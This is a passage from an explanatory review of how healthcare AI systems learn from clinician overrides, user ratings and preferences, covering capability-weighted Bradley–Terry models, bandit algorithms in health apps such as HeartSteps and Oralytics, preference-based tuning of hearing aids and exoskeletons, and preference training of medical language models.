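In the last case, the better response may be to help the clinician. The system could repeat the recommendation with the patient's kidney and potassium results, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

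Clinicians don't label their overrides in this way, so a classifier has to estimate the probability of each type from the action the clinician chose instead, the clinician's past overrides, what colleagues do in similar cases and any reason given. These estimates can be uncertain. A doctor who clicks "will discuss with patient" on the blood-pressure alert may be short of time, may know that the patient dislikes tablets or may be avoiding an unfamiliar drug.

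The framework also separates rejections from modifications. If the system recommends 10 milligrams and the doctor prescribes 5, the change suggests that the drug was right but the dose was too high. A plain rejection carries less information, and if the system does not record what the doctor did instead, there is no second option to complete a preference pair.

### Giving capable clinicians more weight

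Suppose three clinicians receive the same correct recommendation to start the heart drug. The first checks the patient's results and accepts. The second has never prescribed the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third also accepts, but does so for 95% of all recommendations without much thought, a habit known as automation bias. Counting these responses gives two votes for the drug and one against, although only the first clinician assessed the advice.

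Singh and colleagues therefore estimate a capability score, κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, for each clinician in each area of medicine. They use it to set a multiplier, w, on the difference in value in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clinician prefers action A to recommendation B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × [value of A − value of B]))

w = β₀ + β₁κ

The constants β₀ and β₁ are positive, so w rises with capability. For example, if β₀ = 1, β₁ = 2 and the better action is worth 1 more than the worse one, a clinician with a capability of 0.2 has a w of 1.4 and is expected to choose the better action 80% of the time. At a capability of 0.9, w is 2.8 and the expected rate is 94%. Training also multiplies each decision's contribution to the loss by w, so decisions by more capable clinicians have more effect on the estimated values.

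The system has to learn both the values and the capabilities from the same decisions, and it does so by alternating between them:

1. It holds the values fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well those values predict the clinician's decisions.
2. It holds the capabilities fixed and re-estimates the values, giving more weight to the more capable clinicians.
3. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

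This can work only if capability varies among clinicians. If every clinician were equally hesitant about the drug, the system could not tell hesitation from a fault in the recommendation. Adding the classifier for override types makes the estimation harder, because the classifier and the other two models depend on each other. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the three together will settle on stable estimates.

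The values also depend on how the clinic is paid. Doctors paid per visit may refer a patient elsewhere in cases where doctors paid for good results would start treatment themselves, and Singh and colleagues want the model to account for this. But a single value that mixes clinical benefit with payment could teach the system to recommend whatever earns the clinic more, so the developers would need to check clinical benefit and payment separately.

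### When the majority rejects good advice

The weighting is meant to prevent suppression bias, in which a system stops making a correct but difficult recommendation because most clinicians who receive it lack the skill to carry it out. The outcome depends on the size of the weights. Suppose 70 clinicians with a capability of 0.2 reject a correct recommendation, and 30 with a capability of 0.9 accept it. (Singh and colleagues use the 70% and the 0.2 in their own example, but the 0.9 is an assumption.) Treating each decision as a weighted vote gives these totals:

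| Weight per vote | 70 rejections | 30 acceptances | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | Rejections |
| 1 + 2κ | 98 | 84 | Rejections |
| 1 + 5κ | 140 | 165 | Acceptances |

With a weight of 1 + 2κ, each capable clinician has twice the influence of a less capable one, but there are more than twice as many rejections as acceptances, so the system still learns to drop the correct recommendation. It learns to keep the recommendation only when the multiplier on κ exceeds about 3.1, and the override data provide no basis for choosing 5 over 2.

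These totals apply each weight once. If the weight acts both inside the probability formula and as a multiplier on the loss, the direction of the result depends on the squares of the weights. The acceptances then have the larger total at 1 + 2κ (235 to 137) but the smaller one at 1 + 0.5κ (63 to 85), so a weak correction fails whether the weight is applied once or twice.

The capability estimates matter just as much. If the system estimates the 70 hesitant clinicians' capability at 0.4, the rejections win the simple vote however large the multiplier is. Each capable clinician's vote can then count at most 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as much as a hesitant clinician's, but would need to count 2.33 times as much to outweigh the 70 rejections.

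The alternating procedure itself can cause a worse error. If all votes count equally at first, the system learns a low value for the recommendation. In the next step, the 70 clinicians who rejected it appear capable, because the learned values predict their decisions, and the 30 who accepted it appear incapable. Suppose the scores swap, so that the majority gets 0.9 and the minority 0.2. With a weight of 1 + 5κ, the rejections now outweigh the acceptances by 385 to 60, compared with 70 to 30 before weighting, so the correction makes the original mistake much stronger.

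Singh and colleagues describe their framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but this example shows that it also needs an estimate of capability that does not come from agreement with the majority. They propose starting from clinicians' credentials, experience and specialty, but they also plan to weight all overrides equally during the first four to eight weeks, when the wrong values could become established.

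A clinician's job title is only a rough guide to how much weight their rejections deserve. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, first alone and three months later with advice from an AI that was right about 95% of them. When clinicians rejected advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, professors gave the correct answer in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. The junior residents' rejections clearly deserved less weight, but as far as one can tell from such small numbers, the professors' rejections were no more reliable than the senior residents'. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, too, the patterns of behaviour did not appear to follow seniority.

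In the ear study, even the best group was right in fewer than half of its rejections, so most of the resulting preference pairs would not have favoured a correct diagnosis. Because w is never below β₀, the formula assumes that every clinician, however inexperienced, is more likely than not to prefer the better action. If a group tends to reject good advice, giving its rejections less weight only slows the model's movement in the wrong direction. Testing clinicians on cases with known answers would show which groups do this.

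A company that scores clinicians by how well its own model predicts their decisions also risks mistaking fair criticism for a lack of skill, because clinicians who disagree with the model for good reasons will tend to get low scores. Clinicians with high scores can also share a habit or a prejudice. If they wrongly override a recommendation more often for patients from a minority group, the weighting will strengthen that pattern. Singh and colleagues say that the framework needs a fairness constraint before large-scale use.

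### Checking the result against patient outcomes

Singh and colleagues propose a separate test to stop the system from simply learning what clinicians collectively believe. After training, developers compare the model's preferred actions with what happened to patients whose records they had set aside. If those actions are associated with worse outcomes, the developers reject the model and start again, with more weight on the initial estimates of capability. They keep patient outcomes out of the training loss so that the outcomes can serve as an independent check.

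However, simply comparing outcomes can mislead. In the Vanderbilt trial, clots were more common among children whose teams followed the advice, possibly because those children were the sickest. A naive check would have counted this against the advice. Singh and colleagues accept that the check needs statistical methods for estimating cause and effect, such as comparing patients who were equally ill when the clinician decided. Those methods can't adjust for signs of illness that nobody recorded.

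Missing outcomes are another weakness. Records usually include hospital stays and deaths, but they often omit a gradual loss of mobility, and they may be incomplete for patients who change insurers or receive care elsewhere. A model could therefore pass the test while doing badly on the slow decline that chronic care is supposed to prevent.

### Advice that disappears

If a system learns to stop making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so the system receives no evidence that stopping was a mistake. Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose clinicians refer too few patients to cardiologists and override the system's advice to refer. The system then offers that advice less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist get worse, but their records contain no rejected recommendation to link the decline to the missing referral.

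By the usual measures, the system would appear successful, because overrides become rarer once the disputed advice is gone and clinicians appear more capable when their decisions match the model's. Singh and colleagues recommend that developers compare the system with clinical guidelines, track which recommendations it has stopped making, and periodically bring back low-ranked ones to test on cases they have set aside.

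The same problem could affect simpler systems that hide alerts a particular prescriber tends to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that single-site studies have shown such systems to be feasible. Hiding an alert with little clinical relevance spares the prescriber an interruption, but a prescriber who habitually ignores an important warning would train the system to hide that too.

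### Predicting a thumbs-down

Users of language models that answer questions about patients' records can reject an answer more simply, by clicking thumbs-down rather than thumbs-up. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) used these ratings at Stanford to predict, before the system wrote an answer, whether the user would reject it. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff had 74,729 interactions with the system and rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. The researchers kept only the first question in each conversation and removed incomplete records and deliberate tests, which left 878 ratings, a third of them thumbs-down.

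The predictor is a logistic regression with four inputs: a numerical summary of the question's text, the user's type of job, the user's department, and which of two language models would answer. Unell and colleagues selected these inputs using the first three months of data. They then tested the predictor on 427 questions over 19 weeks, adding each week's ratings to its training data before testing it on the next week's questions.

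Its AUROC was 0.719, a 16.3% relative improvement over the 0.618 of a version that used only the text of the question. A version that used only the other three inputs reached 0.715, so the text added almost nothing to them. GPT-4.1 did little better than chance when asked to guess whether the user would accept an answer.

The predictor therefore learned mostly about users and settings. Patient-flow coordinators rejected 69% of the answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 17%. Users rejected 47% of the answers from the older language model and 26% of those from the newer one. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's pacemaker and earlier stents. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expected more detail, but the nurse practitioners may also have asked easier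 questions. With so few ratings, one or two critical physicians could account for much of the gap.

The predictor does not retrain the language model. Its purpose is to trigger some other step, and the choice of threshold determines which steps are practical:

| Predicted risk that triggers a step | Questions flagged (of 427) | Rejected answers caught (of 168) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 | 22 | 0.88 |
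| 0.565 | 135 | 80 | 0.59 |
| 0.365 | 263 | 138 | 0.52 |
| 0.206 | 346 | 158 | 0.46 |
| 0.102 | 415 | 167 | 0.40 |

At the highest threshold, the system could decline to answer. It would withhold only three answers that users approved of, but would still deliver 146 that they rejected. At the lowest threshold, Unell and colleagues propose milder safeguards, such as a warning or an automatic check for invented facts. This setting catches all but one of the rejected answers but flags 97% of all questions, so a hospital might as well check every answer without using a predictor.

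The middle thresholds look more useful. Flagging 263 questions, or 62%, catches 82% of the rejected answers, so a hospital that could not check every answer would gain something from the predictor. Unell and colleagues calculated these figures from existing ratings and did not test whether warnings or abstention helped anyone.

Abstention could also make advice disappear in the way Singh and colleagues describe. Users can't rate answers the system withholds, so if a better language model began to answer those questions well, the predictor would get no ratings reflecting the improvement. Answering a small random share of these questions anyway would keep some ratings coming in.

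### Who leaves feedback

The people who rate answers don't represent everyone who reads them. At Stanford, residents used the system often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more readily. Residents gave 21 of the 878 ratings and fellows (doctors training in a specialty) gave 39, about 7% together. As a rough comparison, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents and fellows made 28% of the 80,465 requests to a similar tool at Duke. A predictor trained on the Stanford ratings will have the least data on some of the system's most frequent users.

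Developers can partly correct this imbalance by giving more weight to ratings from groups that seldom leave them, though 21 ratings are weak evidence about every resident in a hospital. Reweighting by job does not help if annoyed users are more likely to leave ratings than satisfied ones. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and users rate 10% of the bad answers but only 1% of the good ones, the system will collect 10 thumbs-down and 9 thumbs-up, and more than half of its answers will appear to be bad.

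This kind of bias affects precision more than AUROC. If users' decisions to rate depended only on whether they liked the answer, the predictor would rank answers equally well among rated and unrated questions. But if users would reject only 10% of all answers, instead of the 39% in the test data, precision at the highest threshold would fall from 0.88 to about 0.56. Nearly half of the answers the system withheld would then be ones users wanted. Asking a random sample of users to rate their answers would show which figure is closer to the true rejection rate.

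Feedback from volunteers is more reliable for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 comments on Hyperscribe, a product that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. The study comes largely from the company that sells Hyperscribe. One clinician reported that the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. After the developers rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the speech-recognition service, such complaints became much rarer.

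Over three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. The system may have improved, or frustrated users may have stopped commenting. Clinicians wrote the marking criteria for separate tests on 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% through the first three sets of changes to prompts and software structure, then rose to about 95% when the developers switched to newer language models.

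Users can report only the faults they notice. At Duke, clinicians who were formally evaluating hospital discharge summaries found that the tool sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and totaled the doses incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues note that the results looked plausible and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. A busy user might well have given such a summary a thumbs-up, and a model trained on that rating would have learned to repeat the error.

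## How do health apps and devices learn what a patient will accept?

A health app can test whether a prompt changes what people do by deciding partly at random whether to send it, then comparing what people do with and without it. Hospitals that log rejected alerts rarely have such a comparison. Some apps randomize prompts several times a day and adjust the chance of sending one based on how people have responded.

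In what researchers call a just-in-time adaptive intervention, an app checks a person's situation at set times or after certain events, then decides whether to offer support and what kind. For example, HeartSteps, an app for people with mildly raised blood pressure, decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity.

A good moment to send a prompt is when the person is receptive, meaning willing and able to take it up. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) divides receptivity into acceptance, which here means only responding to the prompt, and feasibility, which means being able and willing to do what it suggests at that moment. One participant would do neck rolls when studying alone but would be too embarrassed in a library.

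### Bandit algorithms and Thompson sampling

Most of these apps learn with a bandit algorithm, which balances sending the prompt that has worked best so far against trying others that might work better. If an app sent only the best prompt so far, it would learn nothing more about the rest. The name comes from slot machines, known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler choosing among several machines faces the same problem. A contextual bandit also uses information about circumstances, such as the time of day.

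Thompson sampling uses randomness to handle this trade-off. For each option, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for the average reward, which reflects both its best estimate and its uncertainty. It draws a random number from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and uses the resulting reward to update that option's distribution. Uncertain options sometimes get high draws, so the app keeps trying them.

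Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, give the update for estimates and rewards that follow bell curves. With a single average per option, it becomes

new mean = (old mean / old variance + reward / noise variance) ÷ (1 / old variance + 1 / noise variance)

The noise variance measures how much individual rewards vary around their average. Suppose an app can suggest stretching, with an estimated reward of 0.6, or music, with an estimated reward of 0.5. Both estimates have a variance of 0.04, and the noise variance is 0.16. The algorithm draws 0.48 for stretching and 0.63 for music, so it suggests music. The user declines, so the reward is 0. The estimate for music falls to (12.5 + 0) ÷ (25 + 6.25) = 0.4, and its variance falls to 0.032. The chance that the app picks music next time drops from 36% to 23%.

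A bandit algorithm chooses actions based only on the immediate reward. More complex algorithms also estimate how each action changes a person's future behaviour, but they need more data than most trials can supply. Karine and Marlin note that trials often involve fewer than ten decisions a day and tens to low hundreds of participants. With so little data, bandits tend to do better, even though they wrongly assume that today's prompt has no effect on tomorrow's response.

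### What the reward teaches

Suppose an app's users open 60 of every 100 messages about their step-count streak and go for 6 walks. They open 30 of every 100 plain suggestions to walk and go for 12 walks. The algorithm will learn to send the streak message if it gets a point for each opening, but the plain suggestion if it gets a point for each walk.

Developers may still reward an algorithm for app openings because they can't measure anything better. The app LowSalt4Life 2 helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When the phone detects that the user has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the app's algorithm decides whether to send a reminder, and it earns a point if the user opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that they want users to choose low-salt food,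 but no sensor detects that, and asking people about every meal would be too much of a burden.

Gonzalez and colleagues expect this substitute to work best in the early months. Someone who has learned to shop for low-salt food may stop opening the app, and the algorithm would then treat that success as a failure and send fewer reminders. They accept this because people tire of reminders anyway. Their trial also randomly assigns some people to the app without prompts and compares the groups' salt intake, which could reveal a poor choice of reward.

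MiWaves, an app for people aged 18 to 25 who want to cut down on cannabis, uses a broader measure of engagement. The app asks users to complete a check-in twice a day and then decides whether to send a message. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define the reward as follows:

| Reward | What the user did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did not use the app |
| 1 | Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds but did not complete the check-in |
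| 2 | Completed the check-in but had not thought about or used any idea from the messages |
| 3 | Completed the check-in and had thought about or used such an idea |

Cannabis use is one of the algorithm's inputs, but it does not affect the reward. The algorithm can receive 3 points at every check-in from a user who smokes as much as ever, and receives nothing from one who quits and deletes the app. Ghosh and colleagues reward engagement because they assume that more of it will lead to less cannabis use. A related paper, *reBandit* (2024), adds that researchers need engaged users to assess afterwards whether the messages worked.

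In the pilot trial, all 122 participants used the app for 30 days. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 77% engagement rate with the check-ins. Of the 112 people who completed a final survey, 73% said no message had come at an inconvenient time. On a scale from 1 (too few messages) to 3 (too many), the average answer was 1.95. These are good results for acceptance, but they don't show whether cannabis use fell. The trial had no control group, so they also don't show whether the algorithm raised engagement. People who volunteer to cut down might have completed most of their check-ins anyway. Some participants said the check-ins, rather than the messages, made them notice how much they smoked.

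HeartSteps and Oralytics, an app that encourages toothbrushing, base their algorithms' rewards on the activity itself. HeartSteps uses the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision, and Oralytics uses data from a toothbrush with sensors. These rewards are harder to obtain without a real change in behaviour, but they cover only a short period. If a prompt makes someone take their usual one o'clock walk at half past twelve, the algorithm receives a reward even though the person has walked no further that day.

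A later health outcome would be the most meaningful reward but the hardest to learn from. Blood pressure changes over weeks, and a HeartSteps user has 450 decision times in 90 days, so a single reading at the end would give almost no information about which prompts had helped. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of reinforcement learning (the family of methods that includes bandits), that apps often reward short-term behaviour and that whether this improves lasting health is a separate question.

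Developers can also reward an algorithm for offering things that users might not choose. Grow It! gives adolescents daily challenges based on four ways of coping with stress, such as distraction or seeking support. de Groot, Gadiraju and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps*, worried that adolescents with a free choice would stick to their favourite type. In their design, the algorithm gets 1 − C/5 points for each completed challenge, where C is the number of challenges of that type the person has already completed, capped at 4. The first challenge of a type is worth 1 point, the third 0.6 and the fifth 0.2, so an algorithm that offers only the favourite type soon gets little reward. They tested the design in simulations based on data from 1,181 adolescents.

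### LogMe: a reward for saying yes

Sahu and colleagues tried to put both parts of receptivity into practice with LogMe, an app for students' mental wellbeing. Seventy students at an Indian university used it for two weeks. Every hour from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., the app sent a notification. Students who tapped it reported what they were doing and whether they were with other people, and the app then suggested a short task, such as stretching or listening to music. It asked whether they would do the task at that moment, and their answer set the reward:

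- "Yes" earned 1.
- "Yes, but not feasible right now" earned 0.5.
- "No" earned 0.

This puts willingness and feasibility on one scale, which can hide the difference between them. A task averages 0.5 if every student likes it but nobody can do it at the time, or if half of the students would do it at once and half refuse. The algorithm gives both tasks the same value, although the first needs to be offered at a better time and the second may need replacing.

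LogMe ran a separate Thompson sampler for each of ten activities, such as studying, eating or walking. The starting estimates came from 19 other students, who had said which tasks were feasible during each activity. Sahu and colleagues removed any combination of task and activity that fewer than 40% of those students considered feasible.

The average reward was above the baseline of 0.5 for every activity. This is limited evidence of learning, because 0.5 is the middle of the scale rather than the score of another method, and the study had no group of students who received random suggestions. Removing the least feasible tasks in advance probably also raised the average, so random choices from the remaining tasks might have scored above 0.5 too.

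The survey was also a poor guide to how students would respond in the moment. The 19 students had rated nearly every task as feasible to do while relaxing. In the study, however, relaxing had the lowest average reward of any activity, while exercise had the highest, followed by eating. The comparison is slightly unfair because the app could offer all 16 tasks to a student who was relaxing but only the 9 most feasible to one who was eating. Even so, people with time to spare may not want to spend it on a wellbeing task.

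The reward also left out missed notifications. Students answered 8,162 notifications and missed 2,525, or about 24%. A missed notification never led to a suggestion, so the algorithm learned nothing from it. Students were least likely to respond near the sports grounds, but those who did gave the highest average reward. An algorithm that timed prompts by reward alone would therefore favour a place where most people were probably not carrying their phones. LogMe avoided this mistake because its notification times were fixed, but it also could not learn when not to send a notification. Sahu and colleagues excluded four people who had answered fewer than 20 notifications, so the results leave out some of the least receptive students.

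Sahu and colleagues told the students that they only needed to report their willingness to do the tasks, and nobody recorded whether they did them. The study therefore measured stated intention, though about a particular task at a particular moment. It can't show whether the suggestions improved anyone's mental health.

### When a strong response now weakens later ones

People get used to prompts (habituation), and too many prompts become a burden. In the first HeartSteps study, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days, and the effect of a suggestion shrank the longer they took part. An algorithm that chooses prompts based only on their effect over the next half hour will not account for this decline.

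Suppose a prompt at 8 a.m. leads to 200 extra steps. A prompt at 6 p.m. leads to 350 extra steps if the app was silent in the morning, but only 100 if it also sent the morning prompt, because the user is already tired of being prompted. A simple bandit algorithm sends both prompts, since each one adds steps when it is sent, and gains 300 steps in total. Skipping the morning prompt would gain 350, because that prompt adds 200 steps in the morning but reduces the evening gain by 250.

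Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, built this cost into the decision rule of the app's second version. They measure recent prompting with a number called the dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the last decision

Constant prompting would push the dosage towards 20, and a day without prompts lowers it by about 23%. From the dosage, the algorithm estimates how much future reward a prompt would cost:

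η = γ × (future reward after silence − future reward after a prompt)

The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that sets how much the future counts. The chance of sending a prompt is the probability that its immediate effect exceeds η (eta).

If γ is 0.9 in the example, η is 0.9 × 250 = 225 steps. If the algorithm estimates the morning effect at 200 steps with a standard deviation of 50, the probability that the effect exceeds 225 steps is 31%, so the app would send the prompt on about three mornings in ten. If η were zero, the probability would be almost 100%.

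HeartSteps keeps the chance of a prompt between 10% and 80% when the person is available. It sends nothing when the person is unavailable, for instance because they seem to be driving. The lower limit guards against disappearing advice, because the app always collects some evidence on whether prompts have started to work again. However, people who don't benefit from prompts still receive some.

Liao and colleagues tested the rule on simulated versions of the 37 people in the first study. The rule earned more total reward than an ordinary Thompson sampler for 29 of them. However, the simulated people responded to the same dosage measure that the algorithm used, which probably made its task easier than in real life.

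The first eight people in the pilot of the second version took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than they had in a first week without the app. Seven of the eight improved. The pilot had no control group, and other features of the app might have helped, so this is not good evidence that the algorithm caused the increase.

The rule fell short for two of the eight people. One responded strongly at first, going from 344 steps per half hour to an average of 575, and received many prompts. The response began to fade around 10 July, but the chance of a prompt did not really start to fall until about 16 July, about 30 decisions later. Another person took fewer steps than before, and the estimated effect of prompts fell below zero. The app still had a 20% to 40% chance of sending a prompt at each decision, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high.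 They began revising the algorithm in response.

Prompts can also burden users when the app lacks a basic fact, such as that the user has sprained an ankle. Karine and Marlin propose letting users describe how they feel in their own words. A language model reads the description and blocks any prompt that doesn't fit it. The method outperformed ordinary Thompson sampling in tests where users were sometimes unable to walk, but the users were simulated and another language model wrote their descriptions.

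### Oralytics: a reward with a charge for burden

Oralytics deals with burden in the reward instead of the decision rule. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define it as

reward = Q − C

Q is the quality of brushing: the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is the cost of a prompt. It is zero if the app stays silent. If the app sends a prompt, C is the sum of two charges:

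- ξ₁, if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and has received prompts more than about half the time over the past week
- ξ₂, if the person has received prompts more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush

The limit is lower for good brushers because the team expected them to find prompts annoying sooner. Suppose the penalty ξ₁ is 30, a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, and two people have each been prompted 60% of the time, which is over the limit only for the better brusher. If the better brusher usually brushes for 120 seconds, the reward is 130 − 30 = 100 with a prompt and 120 without one. If the other person usually brushes for 60 seconds, the reward is 70 with a prompt and 60 without one. The algorithm therefore learns to prompt the second person but not the first.

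Trella and colleagues based the penalties for prompts on their beliefs about burden, because their earlier brushing data did not include any prompts. They tuned the size of the penalties in simulations. They judge the finished algorithm on brushing quality alone, so the penalties are worthwhile only if they improve brushing over the whole study.

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, the app decided whether to send each person a prompt. HeartSteps learns separately for each user, but Oralytics used one model for everyone because 140 decisions per person is very little data. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, later compared the two approaches in a simulation built from the trial data. Brushing quality averaged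 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate ones. They concluded that sharing was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds doesn't matter in practice.

They also checked whether the algorithm had learned anything real. An algorithm that acts partly by chance can appear to find a pattern where there is none. The team therefore reran it 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with what it had learned in the trial. They did this for 16 situations and describe three in detail:

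| Time of day | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app the day before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of the time | No | Learned that a prompt helps |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of the time | Yes | Learned that a prompt does not help |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of the time | No | Apparent benefit, probably due to chance |

The first two results make sense, since people who brush badly and have had few prompts have the most to gain. The third is a warning, because the algorithm's estimate had risen steadily during the trial and looked convincing before the check. The results cover only 72 participants because a technical fault spoiled the data from the other seven.

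This analysis does not establish whether Oralytics improved dental care overall, and it left the trial's planned main analysis for later. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes a single-group trial in which everyone received the app, so researchers can't compare people who had it with people who did not. They can still estimate the prompts' short-term effect on brushing because the app decided partly at random when to send them.

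### Tuning a device by comparison

Sensors can record how long someone uses a toothbrush, but not whether a hearing aid sounds natural or a robotic leg brace feels comfortable. Some researchers therefore tune hearing aids and leg braces with preference pairs, in which the user tries two settings and says which is better.

The usual method is preference-based Bayesian optimisation. It treats each setting as having a hidden value for the user, and similar settings as having similar values. A Bradley–Terry formula, or a similar one, links these values to the user's choices. After each choice, the computer updates its estimates for all the settings, including those the user has not tried, and picks the next one to test. It can pick by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random set of values that fits the choices so far and testing the setting with the highest value.

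Suppose a hearing aid has three treble settings (low, medium and high), each is equally likely to be the wearer's favourite, and a setting's value falls by 1 for each step away from the favourite. The wearer compares low with high and chooses high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of that choice is 0.12 if the favourite is low, 0.50 if it is medium and 0.88 if it is high. Dividing each by their total, 1.5, gives updated probabilities of 8% for low, 33% for medium and 59% for high. The wearer then compares medium with high and chooses medium. The probabilities become 13%, 53% and 34%, so medium is the best guess. Real devices have many more settings, but the calculation works the same way.

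Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Users tried different ways of walking, said which they preferred, and could suggest changes, such as a longer step. Three able-bodied people used the method to find their preferred step length, and a further experiment adjusted two features of the gait at once. The method consistently found settings that users preferred. In a follow-up the same year, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, six able-bodied people tuned six features. To keep the number of comparisons manageable, the computer searched along one line through the possible settings at a time.

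In *Perception-Based Personalization of Hearing Aids Using Gaussian Processes and Active Learning* (2015), Nielsen, Nielsen and Larsen tested a similar method on ten potential hearing-aid users with hearing loss. Ten to twenty comparisons, which took five to ten minutes, were enough to adjust up to four settings. Participants significantly preferred the result to their initial fitting, and the method found roughly the same settings when they repeated the process.

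### Is the preferred setting the best one?

These experiments show that a computer can find what a user likes, which may not be what works best. Tucker and colleagues deliberately aimed for comfort instead of a physical measure such as the energy needed to walk. Their follow-up found that preferences were related to how dynamic a gait was, meaning roughly how much it relied on momentum instead of careful balance at every step. This doesn't measure benefit, since a dynamic gait might feel more natural to an able-bodied person and be less safe for someone with weak legs.

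Comfort and benefit can also conflict in hearing aids. Many consonants, such as *s* and *f*, depend on high-pitched sounds, which a new wearer may find harsh after years of not hearing them. Someone who compares settings on the first day might choose less treble and then understand less speech. That preference could change after a few weeks of wear, but a computer that used only the first answers would not detect the change.

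Users' preferences still matter despite both problems, because a hearing aid helps only if the person wears it. An audiologist could first measure how well the wearer understands speech at different settings, exclude those that fall below an acceptable level, and let the wearer compare the rest and choose one. The wearer could repeat the comparisons after a month.

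## How are preferences used to train medical language models?

A language model can answer a patient's question in far more ways than a hearing aid has settings to compare, so developers collect judgements on a sample of answers. They then adjust the model to make it more likely to write answers like those judged better. Some of these judgements come from clinicians or patients, but developers generate many others automatically, without asking anyone which answer they prefer.

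### Supervised fine-tuning and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss adds up over all the tokens in an example:

loss = −Σ log P(next token, given the question and the answer so far)

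Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies to each token the same logarithmic loss that risk models commonly use. It weights every token equally, so a drug name counts no more than a linking phrase. SFT also gives the model only answers to copy, without examples of worse answers to avoid.

People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the differences in score predict those choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the scores are unreliable for answers unlike those that people compared.

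### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's value by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

value = β × log(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability that the model now gives the whole answer, and P_old is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The number β (beta) controls how strongly training holds the model to that original. Putting these values into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

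loss = −log σ(value of winner − value of loser)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Before training, both values are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.3, and training makes the winner twice as likely and the loser half as likely. The difference in value is then 0.3 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.42, and the loss falls to 0.51.

The loss depends only on this difference. If the winner became half as likely and the loser an eighth as likely, the loss would also be 0.51. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the winner less likely, and answers that nobody has compared then become more likely.

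A larger gap between winners and losers also doesn't guarantee many more correct answers. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a very small medical model on exam questions, with the correct option as the winner and each wrong option as a loser. DPO made the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong options 5.2 times as large, but average accuracy on four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. The training mostly widened the gap between options the model already ranked correctly.

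### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a reward for each answer instead of preference pairs. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward determines its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

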